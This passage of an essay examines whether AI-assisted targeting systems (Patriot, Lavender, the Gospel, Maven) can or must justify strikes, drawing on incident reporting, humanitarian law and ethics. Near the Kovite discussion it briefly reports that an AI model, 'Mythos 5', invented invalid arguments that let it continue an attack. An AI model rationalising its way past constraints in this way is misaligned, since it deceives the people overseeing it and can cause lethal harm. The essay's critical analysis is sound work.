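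On 2 April, Patriot missiles brought down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). The military's public summary did not explain why the batteries had misidentified the aircraft, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, but it did find that soldiers had broken standard launch procedures.

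Hawley (2007) writes in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, that operational tests had already shown that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified what it was tracking, but that the crews' training never covered this. The army's own investigators judged the system too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Hawley is reluctant to blame the operators, who did more or less what the army had taught them.

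The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the 30 days of the campaign. Patriot crews shot down two of those aircraft, or fewer than one per 20,000 flights. The software seems far less reliable when measured against the 11 objects that US Patriot units engaged, two of which were friendly aircraft. For a crew deciding whether to fire at a missile symbol, the useful figure is much closer to two in 11 than to one in 20,000. Even an accurate explanation of a single track would not have given the crew that figure.

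The Defense Science Board found that there was often "insufficient data to pin down the exact causes" of the Patriot incidents, even with wreckage, a data recorder and witnesses. It recommended giving operators more control. Its full report is classified.

### A name on a list in Gaza

Much less is certain about the software Israel has used to choose targets in Gaza since October 2023. It includes Lavender, which covers people, and the Gospel, which covers buildings and other sites. Most of the detail about Lavender comes from unnamed insiders, and the Israeli army disputes it.

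*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 and Local Call, reports that the Israeli army used the Lavender system to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination. Six intelligence officers described the system to the journalists and put the number as high as 37,000 at one point. Fortune (2024) reports that in earlier wars the army had allowed such killings only after a thorough assessment showed that the target was a senior Hamas operative.

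The officers said the army had given sweeping approval to use Lavender's lists. According to the passage that Longreads (2024) reproduces, nobody had to check thoroughly why the machine had chosen someone or look at the raw intelligence. One officer described being a "rubber stamp" who spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man, before authorising a bombing.

On this account, the reviewer could learn from a list entry that the system had marked this person, but almost nothing about why. The army had reportedly approved the lists after checking a sample and finding it 90 per cent accurate. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people listed were there by mistake. In the 20-second check, a reviewer could catch an entry that had led to a woman, but not one for a man whom the system had wrongly marked. At 20 seconds each, one officer could check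 all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

The army denies using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts who is one. It describes the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the army may attack. Its analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target is lawful, according to the statement quoted by The Conversation.

The army and the officers contradict each other on what the software does. Both could be right about the checking, because the army described its directives and the officers described what they did under pressure for more targets. The officers' admissions are easier to believe because they reflect badly on the officers themselves, but six accounts are too few to establish how typical the practice was. The army's records of how long each reviewer kept a file open and what evidence they looked at, if they exist,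 could settle much of the dispute.

The Gospel recommends sites to an analyst, who decides whether to pass them on. Aviv Kohavi, a former head of the Israeli army, said it produced 100 targets a day in the 2021 war, whereas analysts had previously found about 50 a year in Gaza. Nobody outside the army knows exactly what data it uses. A think tank's review of the 2021 war found a flaw in its training. Analysts had discarded records of sites they had judged not to be targets, so the system had few examples of such sites to learn from.

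Reviewers of strikes on private homes seem to have had more information than a Lavender entry offered. The target's file reportedly included the number of civilians the strike was likely to kill. A military source also described an algorithm that estimated how many people were still in a building and showed the result as green, yellow or red. This information bears directly on proportionality, but as with a classifier's threshold, a reviewer could not tell from the colour who had set the limit or why.

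The army said it had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza by December 2023. It is unclear how many of them came from the Gospel.

### A school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children. Iranian state media gave a higher figure.

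The US military plans strikes with the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. It combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence on one screen, where officers can click and drag to plan an attack. It can also suggest targets and help rank them. By 11 March, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had hit 5,500 targets, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

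The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound, and American databases still listed it as part of the compound. Walls and separate entrances had since divided the two, and satellite images showed a playground. According to officials' accounts of an unpublished Pentagon inquiry, some analysts noticed these changes, but the information never got into the main targeting database (Chennamkulath, 2026, *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting). The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that investigators found an analyst's note had been lost among systems that did not communicate with each other.

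Accounts differ on how much AI contributed to the deadly school strike in Minab, Iran. In March, former military officials and others familiar with the campaign blamed intelligence work done by people, according to Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026). They thought the compound had probably been on a target list compiled over decades, and that software comparing old and new images might have caught the error. By September, officials describing the Pentagon inquiry listed heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems and compressed timelines among the causes. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site. In the same article, the retired general David Petraeus says he believes a person made the final decision.

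These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. People left a false entry in a database, and the software may have recommended the school because of it. Most of the sources are anonymous, and some may have reasons to favor one explanation. Anyone with a stake in Maven would rather emphasize the stale intelligence, while a commander who approved the strike might prefer to emphasize the software.

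If an officer had asked why the building was on the list, the faithful answer would have been that it was a Revolutionary Guard facility, which was false. Even when an explanation accurately gives the reason for choosing a target, children can be killed if nobody checks whether the facts in it are true.

Three sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed alerts warning that intelligence about possible targets was badly out of date, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The sources said the commanders did this for "expediency". The Pentagon had built the alerts into the platform it uses to develop targets. The alerts are close to what designers of operator displays recommend, since they show people where the machine's information is weakest.

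The reviewers also had far longer than a Patriot crew. Albergotti's sources say reviewers normally look over a planned target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. The rush at Minab seems to have come from wanting a great many targets at the start of a war, and commanders can choose otherwise. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

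In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen writes that within a week of the strike, the first two stages of the military's usual damage assessment had indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third stage, analysts normally review all the relevant intelligence, but as of early July nobody had ordered it. Cohen's sources also said that Central Command had restricted interviews with the service members involved to a handful of officers. A US official said that an independent inquiry had replaced the third stage and needed more time because the failures went back years. Lawmakers said that Central Command had held the inquiry's report since April.

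### An attack whose use of AI stayed secret

In 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, a man named Barakat was riding home with two friends after a day's work at an olive press. Software from Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in images and video, detected their vehicle after the people watching had missed it. The ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters killed both friends and blew off Barakat's right arm.

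This account comes from *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars. Its information about the software's role comes from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Few people knew that AI had played any part until that book came out in 2026.

In Shabibi's account, the software found a vehicle and a person decided to attack it. The most informative answer the software could have given was probably that it had detected something shaped like a vehicle. The commander would have to explain why anyone judged the people inside to be a threat. An operator who knows how accurate the software is would also know to treat its detections with caution. According to Pentagon figures published in 2024 and reported by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather, while human analysts were correct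 84 per cent of the time. Those figures date from years after the attack and do not show how well the software worked that night.

### What stops reasons from reaching people

Different obstacles affect different audiences, and at different times.

| Obstacle | When it matters | Who goes without the reasons | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated records and unconnected databases | Before the strike | Planners and commanders | Minab |
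| Very little time | During | Operators | The Tornado |
| No communication link | During | Operators and commanders | The Tornado; jammed drones |
| Incomplete records | Afterwards | Investigators | The Patriot incidents |
| Secrecy | Afterwards | Legislators, the public and families | Minab; Barisha |
| Risk that an enemy will use the reasons | Afterwards | The public and families | Patriot's classification criteria |

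A crew with one minute to decide cannot study an argument, but an army can explain the general weaknesses of its software months earlier. The Patriot crews needed to learn in training that the system could mistake a landing jet for a missile. They could then have understood a short on-screen message such as "matches on descent only, no reply".

People may not act on a message even when a communications link delivers it. When a US Navy ship mistook one of the Navy's own Super Hornets for a missile and shot it down, the call "Stop shooting at us" came over a voice circuit. The officer on watch gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, according to the inquiry described by Marine Corps Times (2025). This was a failure of people and command, and is not evidence about automated classification.

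The problem is worse for a drone that keeps flying towards a target after jamming has cut its radio link, because it cannot transmit a record of why the target was chosen. If the operator picked the target before the link failed, she can still explain why. If the drone can switch to another target, the record of that choice is stored on board, and the explosion will probably destroy it. The two attacks can look identical from the ground, so a video of the impact is not enough to show that a drone in Ukraine chose its own target. Such a claim needs evidence about the drone's software.

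Some Ukrainian manufacturers are wary of automatic targeting for more practical reasons. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, Livingstone (2026) interviewed a drone developer who saw the Minab strike as a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The article quotes one Ukrainian as saying that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets because they are all camouflaged.

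Armies have a legitimate reason to keep some explanations secret. If the US army had published the exact speeds and angles that made Patriot classify something as an anti-radiation missile, an enemy could have tried to build a missile that stayed outside those ranges. But the British summary of the Tornado inquiry describes the criteria as too broad without giving any figures, so the airmen's families could learn what went wrong without an enemy learning much.

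The same approach would work for much of what happened at Minab. Newspapers have already reported that a database listed a school as a military site, so an enemy would gain little from an official admission. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported in July that about two dozen Democratic senators had asked for an unclassified account of what happened, what went wrong and how the Pentagon would prevent a recurrence. In October the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). Delaying the report until after an election has no obvious connection to what an enemy might learn from it.

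### What survivors and families were told

The Tornado inquiry took about a year, and the British government published a summary two months later. According to the Select Committee on Public Accounts' *Twenty-First Report*, the families of service members killed in friendly-fire incidents received updates throughout the inquiries. They could read which equipment had failed and which instructions were misleading.

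Barakat said that the attack had harmed civilians, but the US military rejected his claim. After an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results. Barakat could hardly have asked why the software had picked out the vehicle, because the software's role was secret. A justification would have been little use to him anyway until the military accepted that he and his friends were civilians.

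Relatives of the children in Minab were also waiting for an acknowledgment. As of June, the United States had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a Revolutionary Guard base, according to Airwars. The Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the administration had not directly accepted blame or formally released its findings, although the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck. When Fox News asked President Trump whether he would release the findings, he replied, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report."

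One man's claim and the silence at Minab cannot establish what survivors in general want, but they suggest that Malle and Scheutz's proposal leaves out an earlier step. Before a family can weigh the reasons for a strike, a government has to admit carrying it out and accept who the victims were. That government can also permanently withhold the drone's justification from everyone outside it.

### Why the cases cannot settle the argument

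None of these cases has a comparison group. Nobody compared Patriot crews who saw only a symbol with crews who also saw an explanation, so it is impossible to know whether an explanation would have saved the Tornado. Albergotti's sources believe that better use of AI could have saved the school, but that is also untested.

The cases are also a skewed sample. Investigators examined the Tornado shootdown because allied airmen died and their government wanted answers, and Lavender became public because insiders talked. The public rarely learns what a reviewer saw in strikes that went well, or in strikes whose victims had nobody to press their claims. Studying the nine missiles that US Patriot units successfully engaged might show whether the same display and training also helped crews act in time, but investigators concentrated on the two mistakes.

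Shabibi reports that civilian harm in Somalia increased after Maven arrived there in December 2017, and finds no evidence that the software reduced it. But the number of US strikes that Maven helped with is classified. Without knowing which strikes those were, outsiders who compare whole campaigns cannot separate the software's effect from other changes in how the United States was fighting.

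## What law and ethics require a justification to show

Whether a strike was justified does not depend on whether people approve of it or whether a government discloses its reasons. Lawyers and philosophers differ on what a justification for killing must contain. Lawyers consider what the commander knew and how carefully she decided. Some philosophers also ask why whoever fired did so, and they doubt that a machine could ever meet this requirement.

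### What the commander would have to show

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, sets out what the three targeting rules require of anyone who launches an attack. For the strike on the compound, the rules require roughly the following.

| Rule | Facts the commander needs | Judgments she has to defend |
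|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Who is in the compound, what they are doing there, and whether this will still be true when the missile lands | The compound is a military target, and the people in it are fighters or civilians taking a direct part in hostilities |
| Proportionality | How likely the missile is to kill the child or anyone else, what further harm the damage may cause, and how likely the strike is to stop the bombing | The expected harm to civilians is not excessive compared with the military advantage |
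| Precautions | What other weapons, times and methods are available, and what has changed since she approved the strike | No other practicable option would put civilians in less danger |

A tank is a military target almost anywhere, but a building like the compound is one only while it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. If the bombers move out overnight, it stops being a military target and the previous day's approval no longer applies.

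People are harder to classify. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. Soldiers may lawfully target him while he is taking the weapons to the enemy, but he stays protected from attack if he wants them for personal gain. A camera would record the same theft either way, so the commander needs evidence of what the people in the compound intend. If she is in doubt, treaty law requires her to presume that they are civilians.

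All this assumes an armed conflict. In ordinary law enforcement, human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort, according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written for the UN weapons talks.

Proportionality requires a commander to weigh all the civilian harm she could reasonably foresee against the concrete and direct military advantage she expects. The harm includes later effects, such as a clinic losing its water because the blast broke a pipe. Destroying the explosives and killing the people about to use them clearly count as military advantage. Lawyers disagree about whether saving civilians from the planned bombing also counts, because that may not be a *military* advantage. The participants in the compound studies were probably comparing one child with the bombers' likely victims, which is a natural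 moral comparison but not quite the legal one. A drone that reported "one life against ten" might therefore satisfy them without giving a legal justification.

Governments also disagree about how much to include in the advantage of an attack. Several, including Britain, France and Germany, hold that commanders should assess the advantage of the attack as a whole, not of isolated parts. The ICRC accepts this for coordinated strikes but insists that the whole must be a finite event with defined limits. Under the ICRC's limit, the commander could perhaps count the strike together with a raid on the group's arms store the same morning, but she could not count it as one small part of defeating terrorism.

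Under the rule of precautions, she would have to explain why she did not wait for the child to leave, use a smaller missile or stop the bombers on the road. She could probably omit a warning, because it would alert the bombers. Her duty continues after she gives the order, and the ICRC says that instructions issued in advance are not enough on their own. Somebody has to keep watching in case a second child walks in.

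### Why there is no formula

Courts judge these decisions by asking what a reasonable commander would have done. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the forces besieging Sarajevo. It asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

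This standard protects a commander from being judged in hindsight, so she has a defence if she searched carefully and a child nobody could have known about died. But it does not excuse carelessness, and commanders who bypass a warning that their intelligence is out of date, as CNN's sources said happened before the Minab strike, can hardly plead ignorance.

"Reasonable" also leaves room for disagreement. In 2000 a committee advising the tribunal's prosecutor on NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia observed that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would be unlikely to weigh military advantage and civilian injury the same way. It added that commanders from different military traditions might disagree in close cases. One commander might therefore strike the compound and another refuse, and both could be within the law.

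A formula for weighing civilian harm against military gain would need a common unit for a child's life and a destroyed bomb workshop, and nobody has one. It would also have to account for changes in a target's value during the war, since a bridge matters more when enemy tanks are about to cross it. Some armies set internal limits on how many civilian deaths an officer may risk without higher approval, but staying below the limit does not make a strike lawful.

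This is a problem for a machine with fixed weights, like the norm-based planner that trades one broken rule against another. If its weights always allow one bystander's death for a successful strike, they would allow the child's death both to stop the bombing and to destroy a parked lorry. A reasonable commander might agree to the first strike but be appalled by the second.

### Doing the right thing for no reason

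Now suppose that a strike on the compound satisfies all three rules, but that the machine that chose the target had no beliefs, goals or values of its own. It helps to imagine two such machines:

- **The tested drone.** Engineers have tried it many times in similar conditions. It reliably picks out bomb factories and holds its fire when the danger to bystanders passes a limit its commander has set for the mission. She has also checked the intelligence on the area.
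- **The lucky drone.** Its software reacted to a shiny roof, and the shiny roof happened to be on a bomb factory.

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser think something is wrong with both strikes. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), they describe a racist who joins the army in a just war because most of the enemy belong to the ethnic group he hates. He kills only lawful targets, but out of hatred. They think it would be wrong to send him if someone with better motives could go instead, even though the same people would die.

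Purves and his co-authors give another example that is closer to the case of a drone, which does not hate anyone. The soldier in this example is a sociopath who takes no pleasure in cruelty but never treats harm to other people as a reason against doing anything. They argue that if it would be wrong to rely on him, it is wrong to rely on a machine that is equally incapable of treating harm as a reason. Philosophers disagree about whether acting for a reason means having a suitable belief and desire or recognising that something counts in favour of an act, but Purves and his co-authors think that machines can do neither.

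An artillery shell has no reasons for killing either, but people don't object to its use on that ground, because the gunner has reasons. The argument therefore depends on the drone being more like a soldier than a shell. If the commander sends the tested drone to a specific compound to stop a specific bombing, her own reasons seem to apply fairly well to the killing. If she lets it patrol a province for a week, she has a reason for the patrol but has never considered the people it ends up killing. The argument is much stronger against the second use.

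Purves, Jenkins and Strawser do not treat the objection as decisive. If machines killed far fewer innocent people than soldiers do, that could outweigh the wrong of killing without reasons. The objection also applies equally to the tested drone and the lucky one, but anyone living under their flight paths would care a great deal which one was overhead. Acting for the right reasons can therefore be at most part of what makes a strike justified.

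### Justification without an explanation

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. They argue that only normative reasons can justify an act, so a justification does not need the decision-maker's own reasons.

Babic and his co-authors doubt that anyone can recover a motivating reason from a complex model. One popular method, LIME, builds a simple model that agrees with the complex one about a single case, and reports how the simple model works. They compare this to fitting a straight line to a curve, where the line can match well at one point but not along the whole curve. The "explanation" given to one person would therefore not hold for the next. They argue that a justification avoids this problem because people can work out whether good reasons support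 a decision without knowing how the machine reached it.

An appeals judge asks whether the trial judge's stated grounds are sound, and does not normally ask whether a trial judge who used to be a prosecutor secretly favours the police. Understanding a rule isn't enough to make people trust it. A rule for allocating organs could be simple, public and fair except that it moved owners of red sports cars down the queue, and people who understood it perfectly would trust it less. People can also trust something without fully understanding it. Scientists still do not fully understand how paracetamol relieves pain, but people trust it because of clinical trials and the institutions that oversee them.

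Babic and colleagues write about hospitals and courts, not war, but their account seems to fit the tested drone. Its commander can describe the intelligence, the danger to the child, the alternatives she rejected and the drone's record in trials. Her description could be a complete justification even if nobody can say which of the software's millions of numbers led it to fire.

The lucky drone is a harder case because all the reasons for destroying the compound still hold, but nobody had good grounds for letting this drone choose it. Babic and colleagues accept that a justification can rest on the outcome, the process or both, depending on the setting. They think a lottery could be a justifiable way to hand out scarce vaccines in an emergency, but would ordinarily be a wrong way to allocate organs. But the law of war requires attackers to verify the target and weigh the expected harm beforehand,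 so a good result cannot justify a strike that nobody had grounds to launch.

The comparison with an appeal court also fails because an appeals judge usually accepts the trial court's findings of fact. An investigator at Minab could not accept the facts as recorded, because the recorded reason for striking the building would have been a good one if the database had been right. The trial judge's grounds are also on record before the appeal begins, whereas after a bad strike, army lawyers could search for any reason that would have made it lawful, including one that nobody had thought of. Babic and colleagues do not object to justifications constructed afterwards, but under the reasonable-commander standard it matters what the commander knew and considered at the time.

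The law therefore falls between the two philosophical positions. Whether a commander acts lawfully depends little on her motives, but it does depend on how she thought through the decision. A commander who hates the bombers may still act lawfully if she checks everything, and kindness does not make it lawful to guess.

Babic and colleagues also doubt that anyone should automate justification, because they think people should decide which moral principles to apply. They seriously disagree with Malle and Scheutz, who want the machine to communicate its justification. For Babic and colleagues, the drone does not have to communicate one, as long as the people who built and sent it can defend what it does.

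### If people are black boxes too

Another reply to the demand for an explanation is that people can't meet it. In *I, Black Box* (2019), Molly Kovite, a US Army reserve lawyer who also advises the American Red Cross, argues that critics of opaque weapons overestimate how well soldiers understand themselves. Kovite draws on experiments such as the one with the swapped photographs, in which people defended a choice they had not made.

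Kovite's military example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly treated a warning of American nuclear missiles as a false alarm. Petrov gave excellent reasons: an attack with only five missiles made no sense, the warning system was new, and ground radar had not confirmed it. But he also mentioned "a funny feeling in my gut", and Kovite thinks this probably drove the decision more than anything else.

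Kovite also describes cases where human judgment failed. In 2011, American soldiers in Afghanistan who had come under attack every day for a week saw what looked like armed men building a fighting position. They called in an air strike, which hit girls cutting grass with sickles. In 2015, American forces mistook a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz for a nearby building held by the Taliban and killed about 40 civilians. Before the strike, one of the aircrew had asked whether the nine people outside might be civilians. The reply from the ground was that the Taliban controlled the compound, so the people were hostile, which took for granted what the crew was asking.

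Kovite's argument works well against anyone who would ban a machine for being opaque but tolerates the same opacity in a pilot. It is weaker as a reply to Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, because a person who is mistaken about his reasons still has reasons. Petrov may have been wrong about which consideration moved him, but he could see that five missiles made a strange first strike.

Kunduz also suggests that stated reasons can be useful even if they are not the real ones. People could notice that the answer was circular without knowing what the speaker was thinking. If anyone on the aircraft had challenged it, the hospital might have survived. Bad reasoning is easier to catch when someone says it aloud, and that alone can make it worth requiring people and machines to state their reasons.

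Kovite expected a machine to be unlikely to make this kind of mistake and explainable software to be easier to correct than a person. That was a reasonable hope for well-designed software in 2019, but Anthropic's Mythos 5 has since invented invalid arguments that let it continue an attack. Her comparison supports the tested drone if trials show that it makes fewer mistakes than pilots. It doesn't support the lucky drone, because a shiny roof isn't evidence of a bomb factory, however poorly pilots understand their own reasoning.

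### Respect for the people killed

Some critics would object to the tested drone even if it never made a mistake. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), Robert Sparrow argues that even enemies in war owe each other a minimal respect, which includes recognising the person they are about to kill as a person. A soldier who fires at another soldier at least does that. Sparrow thinks that if nobody decided to kill this particular man, then nobody gave him that recognition.

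Peter Asaro reaches a similar conclusion by comparing killing with punishment. In *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), he argues that people have a duty not to hand the decision to kill to an automatic process. A court that let software sentence someone to death would deny the defendant the human consideration they were owed, even if the sentence was correct. Asaro thinks a person facing a lethal weapon is owed human consideration too, and that killing without it is arbitrary.

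If these arguments are right, the drone's justification comes too late. Even a flawless account of why the strike was lawful would not answer Asaro's objection that nobody thought about the people in the compound before they died.

The most common reply to the dignity argument is that it rules out too much. A gunner shelling a trench from 20 kilometres away does not consider the men in it one by one, and few people think that this makes all artillery disrespectful. The argument's defenders can answer that the gunner did at least decide to attack that trench. But then the argument's strength depends on how narrowly the commander confines the machine. It is weaker against sending the tested drone to one compound at a set hour, which looks much like firing a shell, than against sending it to patrol a province.

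Other critics of the argument ask what the victims would choose. The child is not a target, and her parents would surely prefer a machine that spared her to a thoughtful pilot who killed her. If autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians, it would be odd to refuse them out of respect for the civilians who would then die. Defenders can reply that some ways of treating people are wrong even when they save lives. Most people would accept this about torture, but it is much less obvious that letting a machine select targets is wrong in the same way.

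A human decision also doesn't guarantee respect. The racist soldier in Purves's example looks at each enemy as an individual and despises him. But a human can show mercy, since a pilot can see a frightened man and decide not to fire. The drone can hold fire only in circumstances its design allows for.

Sparrow accepts that what counts as disrespectful depends partly on convention. Surveys can therefore count against the argument, and in one of them most Americans saw no difference in dignity between an autonomous and a piloted drone. But conventions can be worth defending, and people who got used to machines that kill might lose something even if they no longer felt the loss.

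### Who has to answer

Answering for a killing means being the person others can fairly ask for reasons, and bearing the consequences if those reasons are bad. A drone might do the first, but it cannot bear consequences such as going to prison, losing its rank or feeling ashamed.

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Sparrow argued that nobody can fairly be held responsible when an autonomous weapon selects its own target. The programmers may have warned that the weapon was unpredictable, the commander did not choose the target, and punishing the machine would be meaningless. Yet Sparrow thinks a war can't be fought justly unless someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it.

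Lawyers tend to put the responsibility on the commander. The ICRC argues that a person always decides to launch an autonomous weapon, so the weapon itself doesn't make a "decision" in the legal sense. It considers each strike an attack that begins when someone activates the weapon, though it acknowledges that others disagree. That person must therefore be satisfied beforehand that every strike the weapon could make would be lawful, anywhere in the area where it operates and for as long as it stays active.

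This creates a difficulty for Malle and Scheutz's proposal. If the commander has to make the legal judgment before the drone takes off, a justification the drone gives afterwards cannot replace that judgment. It might be evidence of what the drone detected, or might help show that she was right to rely on the drone. But if she sent the drone out without thinking about who lived in the area, even an excellent justification would not make her conduct lawful.

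It also shows how demanding the law is. She has one building to assess when a drone is sent to a single compound, but she would have to answer for every workshop, kitchen and school chemistry room that a drone searching a city for bomb factories might misidentify as one. Her decision is easiest to justify when the drone is given very little to choose.

Some of Sparrow's responsibility gap remains. Suppose the commander did everything right and a rare fault sent the tested drone's missile into a school. She can explain why she used the drone, but nobody can give a reason for hitting the school, because there wasn't one. The same is true when an ordinary bomb's guidance fails. The commander may deserve no blame, but her government still owes the families an account of what happened, and probably compensation.

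The philosopher Nathan Wood describes the commander's role in a way that does not require her to see inside the machine. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026), he suggests treating opaque systems at first rather like dogs, and calling the people who work with them "handlers" instead of "users". A dog handler cannot read the dog's mind, but she knows from training it how it behaves, what confuses it and when to keep it on the lead, and she is responsible if it bites a child. Wood argues that the same arrangement would make clear who is responsible for what an autonomous weapon does.

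Wood also argues that a handler should consider two kinds of trust in a system separately. Drawing on work by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, he distinguishes trust in performance (whether the system is capable and reliable) from moral trust (whether it is sincere and ethical). A weapon may find and destroy vehicles very reliably but fail to detect civilians beside them. Another may strike less reliably because its safeguards keep stopping it, and deserve more moral trust for that reason.

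The comparison with dogs fits the tested drone well, and it puts the effort into training people and limiting the weapon's use rather than making the weapon produce explanations. But a handler may work with one dog for years and is usually close enough to call it back, whereas a commander may never have used this drone before, a recent software update may have changed it, and the enemy may be jamming her radio. Wood admits that the comparison is imperfect and treats it as a starting point. He hopes that people will eventually regard such systems as collaborators. That may make it harder to tell who is responsible, because people share responsibility with collaborators in a way they do not with dogs.

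### What official texts require

Among the official bodies, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) comes closest to requiring explanations. The 2026 edition of its position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, describes using a weapon whose output the user cannot understand, predict or explain as "tantamount to blind firing". The ICRC wants a treaty to ban such weapons, and it thinks weapons that keep learning after launch would probably already be unlawful.

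The proposed ban is worded to cover weapons whose *effects* people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, so it does not conflict with Babic and colleagues as much as it seems to. A commander would need to know what the sensors respond to, what the weapon counts as a target, and how weather or enemy tricks might fool it. The ICRC compares this to knowing that smoke can defeat a laser-guided bomb. The commander would not need to know why the software gave one building a score of 0.94 and another 0.93. The ban would therefore rule out the lucky drone but might allow the tested one.

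Trial results are less useful in war than in medicine because an enemy can study a weapon and look for ways to defeat it. An enemy who discovers which signals trigger a drone can put them on a school bus or remove them from a bomb factory. The drone's past success rate is then a poor guide to how it will perform. Someone who knows how the drone recognises a target has some chance of foreseeing this.

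The ICRC would also ban autonomous weapons that target people and limit the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. If the compound is a military target at all, it is only because of how the group is using it. These rules would therefore leave the decision to a person, and the question of whether to accept the drone's justification might not arise.

The US Department of Defense is less restrictive. The January 2023 version of its Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also calls for controls that trained operators can readily understand, and technology and data sources that the relevant staff can audit and explain. Senior officials must also approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

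The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each target. The explanations it requires are for operators, engineers and auditors. It does not require the weapon to justify a strike, or anyone to explain one to the victims' families, so an army could comply fully and still say nothing about Minab.

At the UN, governments have discussed these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In July 2026, a draft report of the convention's expert group required the weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and the ICRC urged states to keep that clause. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026), who favours a treaty, describes the report the group adopted that September as heavily watered down, but this judgment is about the whole report rather than that clause.

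Governments also disagree about what words like "control" and "human judgment" commit them to. According to a UN transcript, Türkiye said that the report's references to these concepts set no new legal standards and should not be read as requiring constant direct human control.

According to Løvold, a clear majority at the review conference in November at first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding agreement by 2028. The convention works by consensus, so any state can block a decision. At about two in the morning on the final Saturday, delegates were considering a text under which states would "negotiate" an instrument including "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, the text had "elaborate" in place of "negotiate" and no longer included "prohibitions and restrictions".

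Jurist reports that the expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and that states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. Russia maintained that existing law covers the weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating binding rules. The conference's Swiss president called the outcome a significant step forward, while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will have to pursue them outside the convention, as many did in the 1990s to ban anti-personnel mines.
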